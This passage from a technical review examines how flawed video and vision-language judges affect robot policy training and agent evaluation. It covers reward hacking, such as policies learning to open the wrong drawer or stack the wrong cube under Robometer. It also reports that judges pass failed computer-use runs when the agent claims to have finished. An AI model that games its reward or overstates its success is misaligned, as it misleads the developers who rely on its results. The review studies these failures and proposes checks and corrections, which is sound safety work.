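Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, applied this to language models that learn by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In their analysis, wrong answers die out if 1 − *a* − *b* is positive and take over if it is negative. Within each case, the amount of error affects only how long this takes. When they trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted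 rewards, it went from improving to getting worse at about the predicted point. The analysis assumes that the model sometimes gets the answer right, because training can't reinforce something that never happens, and the same limit applies to a robot that never succeeds.

A judge's errors can slow learning considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) showed how to correct the reward when the error rates are known. If the judge mistakes failures for successes at rate *a* and successes for failures at rate *b*, the agent receives (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*) for each "success" verdict and −*a*/(1 − *a* − *b*) for each "failure" verdict. With both error rates at 0.2, these rewards are 1.33 and −0.33. On average, a true success then earns 1 and a true failure earns 0. But the corrected rewards vary more, so the agent needs more experience. For one standard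 learning algorithm, the amount grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)².

The factor 1 − *a* − *b* is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which gives a rough idea of what the scores on FailBench would mean for training if the errors were of this harmless kind:

| Balanced accuracy | 1 − *a* − *b* | Experience needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | up to about 1.2 times |
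| 0.77 (best model, average over all datasets) | 0.54 | up to about 3.4 times |
| 0.60 (best model on assembly) | 0.20 | up to about 25 times |
| 0.52 (average model on assembly) | 0.04 | up to about 625 times |

A developer could live with a factor of 3.4 in a simulator, but hardly with a factor of 25 on a real arm.

Training can be more tolerant than this bound suggests. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on programming problems, with unit tests as the true reward. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score, roughly the share of tests its programs passed, from 0.487 to 0.890. They then inverted all the test results for a random share of the groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within one point of the error-free result, and with 30% it was about two points below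 it. The 20% result is uncertain by a few points in either direction, but even the lower end of that range is far above the untrained model's score.

However, these errors were drawn at random again each time the model attempted a problem, so it couldn't learn what caused them. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871 at its best, compared with 0.900 for the error-free reward, while a 4-billion-parameter judge led to only 0.704. The two judges differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, and each result comes from one run, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

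### When errors depend on what the agent does

Video judges don't make errors at random. They miss some kinds of failure much more often than others, and an agent can change how often it fails in each way. Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and can do one of two things:

| Behaviour | True success rate | What the judge does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the middle drawer | 50% | passes 80% of successes and 20% of failures | 0.50 |
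| Pull the upper drawer | 0% | passes 90% of failures | 0.90 |

The policy with the highest expected reward always pulls the upper drawer and never succeeds. Training that moves a policy towards this behaviour produces reward hacking, in which the policy increases its measured reward by doing something the task-setter did not want.

A test of the judge before training might not reveal the problem. If the untrained robot pulls the upper drawer in 5% of its attempts, the judge's balanced accuracy across all attempts is 0.77, as high as the best model's average on FailBench. A judge without this fault would score 0.80. The formula for harmless errors would predict that training takes about three or four times as long, but training would fail completely.

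### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

In the formula for harmless errors, *a* and *b* are interchangeable, but in practice false positives seem to do more damage, at least when the agent rarely succeeds.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested how reward errors affect a robot arm learning to move its tip to a given point. They randomly withheld some rewards when the arm reached the point (false negatives) or gave rewards when it had not (false positives). The arm learned the task even with a very large false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

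They explain that after a false negative, the agent can still find its way to the goal through other rewards, while a false positive encourages it to return to the wrong place. This can't be the whole explanation, because the flips were random and no wrong place was consistently rewarded. The rarity of success probably matters too. Suppose the arm is at the goal in 10 out of 1,000 time steps. A false-negative rate of 20% removes 2 of the 10 rewards, but a false-positive rate of 20% adds 198 undeserved ones. With either error, reaching the goal yields 0.8 more reward on average than missing it, but the variance of the reward is about 20 times larger with the false positives. The agent therefore needs much more experience to notice the difference.

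By the same arithmetic, the two kinds of error are equally harmful to an agent that succeeds half the time. This may partly explain why the programming model coped so well with errors, since it passed about half of the tests before training. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but their design couldn't establish whether one kind of error is generally worse.

#### Games where the judge was worse than nothing

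Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested older CLIP-type judges in three games where rewards are rare. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player must find keys and avoid deadly falls. In the MiniGrid task, the agent must visit objects in a given order. The researchers wrote out the steps of each task and gave the agent extra reward when its recent behaviour resembled the current step, as measured by cosine similarity. The judge Pixl2R used only the current frame, while ELLM− used changes over time.

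For comparison, one agent received only the game's own reward, and another also received a reward for seeing something new. Higher scores are better:

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Game and novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Game and Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Game and ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Game, novelty and ELLM− | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

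In MiniGrid and Crafter, the agents did worse with a judge than with no extra reward. Adding ELLM− to the novelty reward also removed much of the improvement that novelty had produced. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the differences were small, but the judge gave rewards even when the character fell off a cliff. The judges also gave high scores when a video was played backwards or when "do not" was added to the instruction, so the agents could collect rewards without following the instructions.

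To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built an artificial judge that knew the correct answers. In one version, they removed the reward from some of the states that should have earned it (false negatives). In the other, every correct state earned its reward, but the agent also got a small one-off reward of 0.1 at some other places on the map (false positives). The false positives lowered the final score more. The comparison isn't quite even, because a given percentage of the map covers many more places than the same percentage of the correct states. The group acknowledges that its tasks, with very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

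#### An assembly robot that never succeeds

Modern VLMs can cause the same problem. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used Qwen3-VL-8B as a success detector for a simulated arm that had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The model often reported success as soon as the arm had lifted the nut. During training, the model's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs.

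In another of their tasks, an arm puts a can in its place. With the standard instruction, the judge passed every successful clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With a rewritten instruction, it passed none of the unfinished clips but rejected 31.2% of the successful ones. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84, yet policies learned clearly better with the new instruction. The group measured these error rates on clips from the few demonstrations it had used to rewrite the instruction, so the rates may have differed during training. Still, the result suggests that passing unfinished clips does more harm than rejecting successful ones.

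A similar effect appeared on a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot. With the rewritten instruction, the arm learned about as well as with correct rewards, and after around 100 attempts its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the standard instruction.

Some developers now accept more false negatives to avoid false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a judge that answered yes or no passed too many failed rollouts, so the researchers counted a rollout as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 rollouts they labelled by hand.

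### When success and failure rise together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on reward models that could tell most successes from failures. The policies succeeded more often, but they also acted on the wrong object more often. Checking whether a robot ever succeeds would easily reveal the assembly robot's failure, but it would miss this problem.

Their main reward model was Robometer, which estimates the progress and the probability of success at each frame of a video. Its developers had good reason to recommend it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as with the best alternative in several kinds of robot learning. (This is a different group from the one that surveyed 114 reward methods.)

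#### The drawer experiment

A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open and doesn't complete the task. The robot starts with a policy that succeeds in 17.2% of attempts and makes a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. It then practises for 5,040 attempts, and its reward after each one is Robometer's estimate of the probability that it succeeded. For comparison, other copies of the policy get a reward based on how far the middle drawer is actually open, read directly from the simulator.

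The group tested every trained policy on the same 512 starting situations. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True position of the drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are three to five points. The success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures both increased in every Robometer run. The true reward raised success at least as much without a clear change in wrong-object failures, so the extra failures came from the reward model, not the training method. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results.

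Most of the change came from attempts in which the robot had previously achieved little. When the group repeated the experiment with a different starting policy, 302 of these attempts turned into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes. The robot mainly learned to open drawers, without learning which one to open.

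The group then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one, without any further training:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true position of the drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 attempts. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points.

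#### How a good accuracy figure hides the fault

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85.0% of the time. This figure, called the AUROC, is the pairwise accuracy for pairs of one success and one failure, and chance is 50%. It combines two very different results:

- against failures in which the robot opened neither drawer properly, 91.4%
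- against wrong-object failures, 53.9%

Only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, were wrong-object failures, so the overall figure is

0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85%

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 76%. A developer who saw only that figure would probably have considered the model imperfect but usable.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names. They kept the same videos but changed the instruction to "open the top drawer". Attempts that opened the middle drawer should then have scored lower, but their average rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while the average for attempts that opened the top drawer fell from 0.62 to 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. Robometer's scores therefore reflect the kind of task but not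 which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward 8B also gave higher scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer when the instruction named the top one.

This seems to conflict with FailBench, where models usually noticed when a robot had picked up the wrong object. But different objects usually look different, while these drawers differ mainly in position. FailBench also used mostly different models as judges.

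#### Which behaviours become more common?

A short calculation shows why wrong-object failures can grow even if successes score higher. Training usually tries to raise the reward without moving the policy too far from where it started. For outcomes *i* with old shares *p*ᵢ, new shares *q*ᵢ and rewards *r*ᵢ, it maximises

Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The shares have to add up to 1, so at the best point a small increase in any share must be worth the same:

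*r*ᵢ − β(ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) + 1) = constant

Solving for *q*ᵢ gives

new share ∝ old share × exp(reward/β)

Take β = 0.5 and a robot with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Old share | Reward | Old share × exp(reward/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 38% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 0.97 | 37% |

Successes become nearly twice as common, and wrong-object failures increase by almost as large a factor. Both score far above the average reward of 0.40, which is low because many failures score poorly. When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its reward is above average. A failure can therefore become more common without scoring higher than a success.

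A smaller β means stronger optimisation, and then it becomes important which outcome scores highest. The last column swaps the two rewards, so that wrong-object failures earn 0.80 and successes 0.75:

| β | Success / wrong object, if success scores higher | Success / wrong object, if wrong object scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% / 15% | 20% / 15% |
| 0.5 | 38% / 26% | 34% / 28% |
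| 0.1 | 68% / 31% | 44% / 55% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 10% / 90% |

If the judge scores success higher than wrong-object failures, strong optimisation eventually removes those failures. If it scores wrong-object failures higher, the success rate rises at first and then collapses. A developer who stopped at β = 0.5 would see the success rate rise in both cases.

Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse when they trained only a small part of a policy that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. Training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Robometer scored successes above wrong-object failures in only about 20% of pairs. Over five training runs, successes in 224 test attempts fell from 43 to 15, while wrong-object failures rose from 41 to 187. Training on the true outcome instead produced 173 successes.

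The formula is only an approximation, because real rewards vary within each outcome and training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. In the main drawer experiment, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Both measured increases were about 10 points.

#### A prediction made before training

A stacking task tested the rule more strictly. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, but there is another cube on the table. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position. If it favours one position, it stacks the cube in the other position less often, so correct and wrong-object stacks compete directly. A wrong-object stack should therefore become more common only if it scores higher than a correct stack, not just higher than the average attempt.

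Robometer gave higher scores to stacks built with the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. With a nearly red decoy, this preference outweighed the colour of the cube. The group wrote down a prediction for each of three set-ups before training:

| Position of the correct cube | Colour of the decoy | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
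| First | nearly red | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | nearly red | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | nearly red or blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two harmless set-ups, training on Robometer also raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping the two cubes made a useful reward harmful, even though the robot, task and reward model stayed the same.

#### A check and a repair

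The rule gives developers a check that they can run before training:

1. Record the starting policy's attempts.
2. Label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all of them with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

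In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the check would have given a clear warning. The check was right in all nine of the group's experiments with full training, and the group made seven of those predictions beforehand. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand, while one training run needed 5,040.

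The check has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide which attempts compete with each other, which isn't always obvious, as the stacking task shows. The check also finds only failures that the starting policy already makes and that someone has thought to label, so it would miss a trick that the robot discovers during training.

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. In the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

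Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking set-up where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, against 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward.

Simpler changes didn't work. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back made no difference. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because 85 of the original 88 had nudged another drawer. Training more gently only delayed the increase in wrong-object failures. The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't correct a reward during training on a real robot.

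### Do more accurate judges still train better agents?

More accurate reward models usually train better policies, at least when policies are judged by task success. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy, mostly versions of one model saved at different stages of its training. The more accurate a reward model's progress scores were on recordings it hadn't seen, the better the policies became, with a correlation of 0.83. Versions of the same model probably make similar kinds of errors and differ mainly in how many. When reward models differ in this way, their average error should predict learning well.

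They also trained a real robot arm on two new tasks, with rewards from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B therefore provided most of the benefit of human rewards, and some of the remaining gap could be chance because there were so few attempts. Gemini was much less useful for training, even though its average error on RoboRewardBench was only a quarter of a level larger than RoboReward's.

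A reward model that works well on one robot may not work elsewhere. Gumbsch and colleagues also used RoboReward as the reward in four simulated tasks, and the resulting policies almost never succeeded. The tasks were hard, since even policies trained with the true reward succeeded only 60% to 80% of the time. But the simulated scenes also look unlike the real-robot recordings RoboReward was trained on.

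Success rates also can't show whether a robot has learned to do something besides the task. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, RoboReward 8B raised success by 5.9 points but raised wrong-object failures by twice as much. When they trained the small part of the policy, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10 with the increase in these failures. The amount by which wrong-object failures outscored the average attempt correlated at 0.80 with that increase. These correlations rest on five drawer runs, so they are much less certain than the results of the drawer and stacking experiments.

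## Can agents be compared fairly with a flawed video judge?

A flawed video judge can rank agents correctly if it makes errors at the same rates for all of them. If one agent's failures look more like successes than another's, the ranking can be wrong however many recordings the judge scores. Human labels for a small random sample of each agent's attempts can correct the judge's figures, but distinguishing two similar agents still takes many labels.

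### How errors change a success rate

The success rate that a judge reports follows the same formula as the average reward from a yes-or-no judge. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share *s* of the successes and catches a share *t* of the failures, the reported rate is

*q* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

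Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. They use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

For the video judge in SWE-Game, Chen and colleagues measured *s* = 0.814 and *t* = 0.754. Those figures are for single features of games, but suppose they also held for whole attempts by an agent. Agents with true success rates of 10% and 20% would then get

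- 0.814 × 0.10 + 0.246 × 0.90 ≈ 30%
- 0.814 × 0.20 + 0.246 × 0.80 ≈ 36%

The judge ranks the two agents correctly, but it makes the weaker agent's success rate look three times as high as it is and shrinks the difference between the agents from 10 points to 5.7. The correction recovers the true rate, which for the weaker agent is (0.303 + 0.754 − 1) / 0.568 ≈ 0.10.

Correcting the reported rates can't recover the lost precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two agents at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 attempts per agent with perfect labels and about 1,070 with this judge. The corrected rate is also sensitive to errors in *t*, the share of failures the judge catches. Chen and colleagues estimated *t* from 748 defects, which leaves a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If *t* is actually 72%, a reported success rate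 of 30% means a true rate of about 4%, not 10%. A reported rate below 24.6% gives a negative corrected rate, either by chance or because the estimated error rates don't apply to this agent.

Success rates from different judges aren't comparable without such a correction. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 VLMs on 1,019 recordings of agents that operate computers and phones. Each judge received the agent's last five screenshots and the text of its reasoning and actions. Three people labelled every recording independently, and senior reviewers examined the quarter on which they disagreed. The published values of *s* and *t* show what each judge would report for two agents with true success rates of 40% and 50%:

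| Judge | Successes accepted (*s*) | Failures caught (*t*) | Reported for 40% | Reported for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 72% | 77% |

If one laboratory uses Qwen3-VL-30B and another uses Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker agent can come out 21 points ahead.

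### When one agent's failures are more convincing

Using one judge for all agents removes that problem, but the judge's error rates can still depend on the agent. Suppose agent A usually fails plainly, for example by never touching the object. Agent B often comes close and fails at the last moment:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 35% |
| Successes the judge accepts | 80% | 80% |
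| Failures the judge passes | 5% | 40% |
| Reported success rate | 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 35% | 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 54% |

The worse agent, B, leads by 19 points. More attempts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. A smaller difference in error rates would also reverse the order, because B moves ahead once the judge passes more than about 11% of B's failures.

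The Rogan–Gladen correction widens B's false lead if the developer uses one value of *t* for both agents. If both make the same number of attempts, the judge passes 23.2% of their combined failures. Using that figure as *t* for both gives corrected rates of 21% for A and 54% for B, so B's lead grows from 19 points to 33. Using a separate *t* for each agent gives the true rates, 40% for A and 35% for B.

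#### A reversal on a real robot

For *AutoEval*, one of the best-tested automatic evaluations, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations where a robot arm tests policies around the clock. After each attempt, a 3-billion-parameter VLM answers a question about an image of the scene, such as whether the drawer is open. Another policy then resets the scene for the next attempt. One station ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours, and a person had to intervene only three times.

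The group trained each judge on about 1,000 labelled images of its scene and used it only if its accuracy exceeded 95% on about 100 other images. The group then compared the automatic success rates of six policies on five tasks with those from evaluations run by people. The average correlation was 0.942. To measure how serious the ranking errors were, the group took each policy and found the largest human-measured gap in success rate between it and any policy that the automatic ranking had placed in the wrong order relative to it. The average of these gaps over policies was 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

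These averages hide a large error on one task, folding a cloth:

| Policy | Successes in 50, automatic | Successes in 50, human |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 | 12 |
| Open π₀ | 12 | 3 |
| SuSIE | 9 | 10 |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 8 |
| Octo | 4 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |

The automatic evaluation ranked Open π₀ second, but the human evaluation ranked it fourth. For this task alone, the counts give a correlation of 0.72 and a ranking error of 6.3 points. On two other tasks, both with a toy eggplant, the two evaluations had identical counts for every policy, which improved the averages.

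The error also affects the overall result. Across all five tasks, the automatic evaluation puts Open π₀ clearly first, with 141 successes in 250 attempts against 128 for MiniVLA. In the human evaluation they are practically tied, with 126 for Open π₀ and 127 for MiniVLA. The automatic evaluation counted 29 more successes than people did across all policies, and 15 of those were Open π₀'s.

The cause of the difference on the cloth is unclear. People counted an attempt as successful if the robot folded the cloth at least a quarter of the way diagonally, but the judge classified the cloth only as folded or unfolded. A policy that often made small folds could therefore have scored higher with the judge. Some of the difference may also be chance. In a separate check of 50 attempts by Open π₀ at moving the eggplant to a sink, three were wrongly counted as successes, which Zhou and colleagues attribute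 to failed resets. If the eggplant was already in the sink when the attempt began, even a perfect judge of the final image would have passed it.

The accuracy test on 100 images could not have revealed this. A person steered the robot to collect the training images, and the test images were similar, so good accuracy on them is little evidence of how well the judge handles a particular policy's near misses.

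Comparisons can also be unfair when the judge is accurate, because test conditions can change. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same policy nine times in a row, its success rate fell after about eight hours because the robot's motors had overheated. A policy tested late in the queue would have looked worse than it was. The stations now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

#### Long runs and confident reports

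Judges of computer use are also more lenient towards some kinds of failure than others. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with the automatic checks in OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks. The share of failures that the judges passed rose from 20% to 37% once a run exceeded 16 steps. They say this is because the last five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. OSWorld's checks also contain errors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

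Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time, but one fails in short runs and the other in long ones. If the judge treats their successes alike, the second agent scores about 0.60 × 17 ≈ 10 points higher just because its failures take longer.

The agent's own account of its work also affects the verdict. On the OSReward recordings, removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots did. Sun and colleagues found that judges often accept a failed run when the agent claims at the end to have finished. An agent that confidently claims success may therefore outrank a more candid one with the same results.

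### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

A developer who can't assume equal error rates can estimate the judge's error separately for each agent. Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. Suppose the developer records 1,100 attempts by an agent, has the judge label all of them, and picks 100 at random for a person to label. The estimated success rate is

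average verdict on the other 1,000 + average of (human label − verdict) on the 100

Labels and verdicts are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second term, called the rectifier, estimates how far the judge is off for this agent. Adding it removes the judge's error on average, however accurate the judge is.

In 100 typical attempts by agent B, the judge passes 26 failures and rejects 7 successes. The rectifier is (7 − 26)/100 = −0.19, which lowers B's success rate from the reported 54% to the true 35%. In 100 typical attempts by agent A, it passes 3 failures and rejects 8 successes, so the rectifier raises A's rate by 5 points.

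| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 35% | 54% |
| Average correction | +5 points | −19 points |
| Corrected rate | 40% | 35% |
| Standard error of the corrected rate | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Standard error with the 100 human labels alone | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |

For A, the combined estimate is as precise as about 184 human labels. For B, it is less precise than the 100 human labels alone, because the judge is wrong so often that its verdicts add more noise than information. The developer could give the verdicts less weight in both terms and still remove the bias, but even the best weight would reduce B's standard error only to about 4.4 points.

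The 100 labels per agent remove B's false 19-point lead, but they don't establish that A is better, because the corrected difference of 5 points has a standard error of 6.7. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take well over a thousand human labels per agent, with or without the judge.

#### What the method assumes

The person has to label a random sample of the attempts the estimate covers. If the developer picks the clearest videos, or only those on which the judge seemed unsure, the simple average gives the wrong correction. The method also treats the human labels as correct. When people disagree about a recording, or the camera hides a contact from everyone, errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected rate.

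Each agent needs its own sample. Applying A's correction to B would raise B's rate from 54% to 59%. Pooling the two samples would lower both rates by 7 points and leave the false lead unchanged. A new version of an agent also needs a new sample, because training can make the failures that a judge passes more common.

Simulators are another cheap substitute for human evaluation, and the correction their results need can vary widely between policies. Zhou and colleagues also tested their policies in a simulated copy of the eggplant scene. On the task of moving the eggplant to a basket, Open π₀ succeeded 45 times out of 50 in simulation but 7 times on the real robot, while MiniVLA succeeded 10 times in simulation and 38 times on the robot. To match the real results, the simulated success rate would have to be lowered by 76 percentage points for Open π₀ and raised by 56 for MiniVLA.

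#### A use in robot evaluation

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to robots. Their imperfect labels came from a simulator instead of a video judge, but the correction works the same way. They tested a policy on 60 real objects, repeated those tests in simulation, and added up to 700 simulated objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Combining them narrowed the confidence interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16, and required over 25% fewer real trials than real-world testing alone for the same precision.

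With a second policy, the benefit depended on where the objects started. Across four starting positions, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. Badithela and colleagues note that the variance of the rectifier can change with the task, the scoring and the policy, so a developer has to check for each agent whether the automatic labels help.

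The time people need to label recordings also varies widely. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person can review 50 of AutoEval's recorded attempts in one to two minutes, so checking all 1,500 attempts in their comparison would take an hour at most, and there is little reason to rely on the judge alone. The OSReward labels took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 recordings, or about 47 minutes each, because the runs can last 100 steps and several people examined each one. A small human-labelled sample is far more valuable for recordings that take this long to check.

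### Checking a judge in one place and using it in another

Some evaluations measure a judge's accuracy on one kind of video and then use the judge on another. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video generator on robot recordings. In their system, now called WorldGym, the policy chooses an action, the generator produces the next frames, and the policy responds to them. GPT-4o then judges from some of the frames whether the robot succeeded.

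Navasardyan and colleagues point out that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on labelled recordings from one real-robot dataset, but WorldGym then applied it to generated videos. Even for real recordings, 0.89 was a favourable result, since GPT-4o averaged only 0.69 on FailBench.

Generated videos add another source of error because they can show outcomes that would not happen in reality, even if the judge assesses the video correctly. Quevedo and colleagues found that realistic contact with objects was still difficult to generate. Their system underestimated policies whose actions resembled the generator's training data and overestimated the others. Because this error varies between policies, it can reverse a ranking, although their system ranked the policies they tested correctly.

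Later work has changed the judge or its instructions. *World-Gymnast* (2026) includes a warning in GPT-4o's prompt that the video may contain artifacts from the generator. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and compares the success rates of three policies on 17 tasks with those measured on real robots. This comparison is a better test of the final success rates, but it checks the generator and the judge together, so their errors could cancel out for these policies but not for others.

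#### Human comparisons in many laboratories

*RoboArena* (2025) compares robot policies using human evaluators instead of a video judge. Evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies without knowing which is which, and say which did better. A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), 612 such comparisons produced a ranking closer to that of an exhaustive evaluation than conventional testing at a single site did. The system uses only one type of robot arm, and letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard to test the effect of a single factor such as lighting.

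Comparing policies in pairs gives both the same task, so neither gains from an easier one. It doesn't protect against a judge that mistakes one policy's failures for successes more often than the other's. Suppose the video judge from the earlier example compared agents A and B, and an agent won a pair when it alone was judged successful. B would win 69% of the decided pairs, although A would win 55% with correct labels. *R2S-Eval* (2026) says that using repeated pairwise VLM judgements to produce validated policy rankings is still "underexplored".

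## Which remedies narrow the gap, and by how much?

Several remedies produce large gains, but mostly on tests that resemble their developers' own data. Training a VLM on robot recordings can make it a much better reward model. But when Navasardyan and colleagues used FailBench to compare trained judges with the models they were trained from, none of the judges did better. As of late 2026, careful prompting of strong general models looks at least as promising, though it has had few trials on real robots.

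### Training on robot recordings

#### RoboReward

Lee and colleagues tried to fix the shortage of failures in robot data by turning successful demonstrations into failures. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each of many collections and either changed the instruction or cut the video short, as they had for their benchmark. To change the instruction, they had a VLM describe the video and then a language model propose tasks that the video shows only partly completed or not completed at all.

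With recordings from RoboArena, this produced 45,072 training examples. The group trained Qwen3-VL to give the right score for each, leaving its image encoder unchanged. On RoboRewardBench, the mean absolute error of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.892 to 0.665.

The group also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on parts of the data:

| Training data | Error, all recordings | Error, RoboArena only |
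|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos (full recipe) | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse overall. It had probably learned to give high scores, since every demonstration outside RoboArena had a score of 5. Adding artificial failures made the model better overall than it was before training, but made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural.

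All three trained versions had already learned from RoboArena's natural failures, so they may have had little left to gain on that part of the benchmark. The failures in the rest of the benchmark were made with the same two editing methods as the training examples, so the large overall improvement is mainly evidence that the model can handle failures made this way.

#### Robometer

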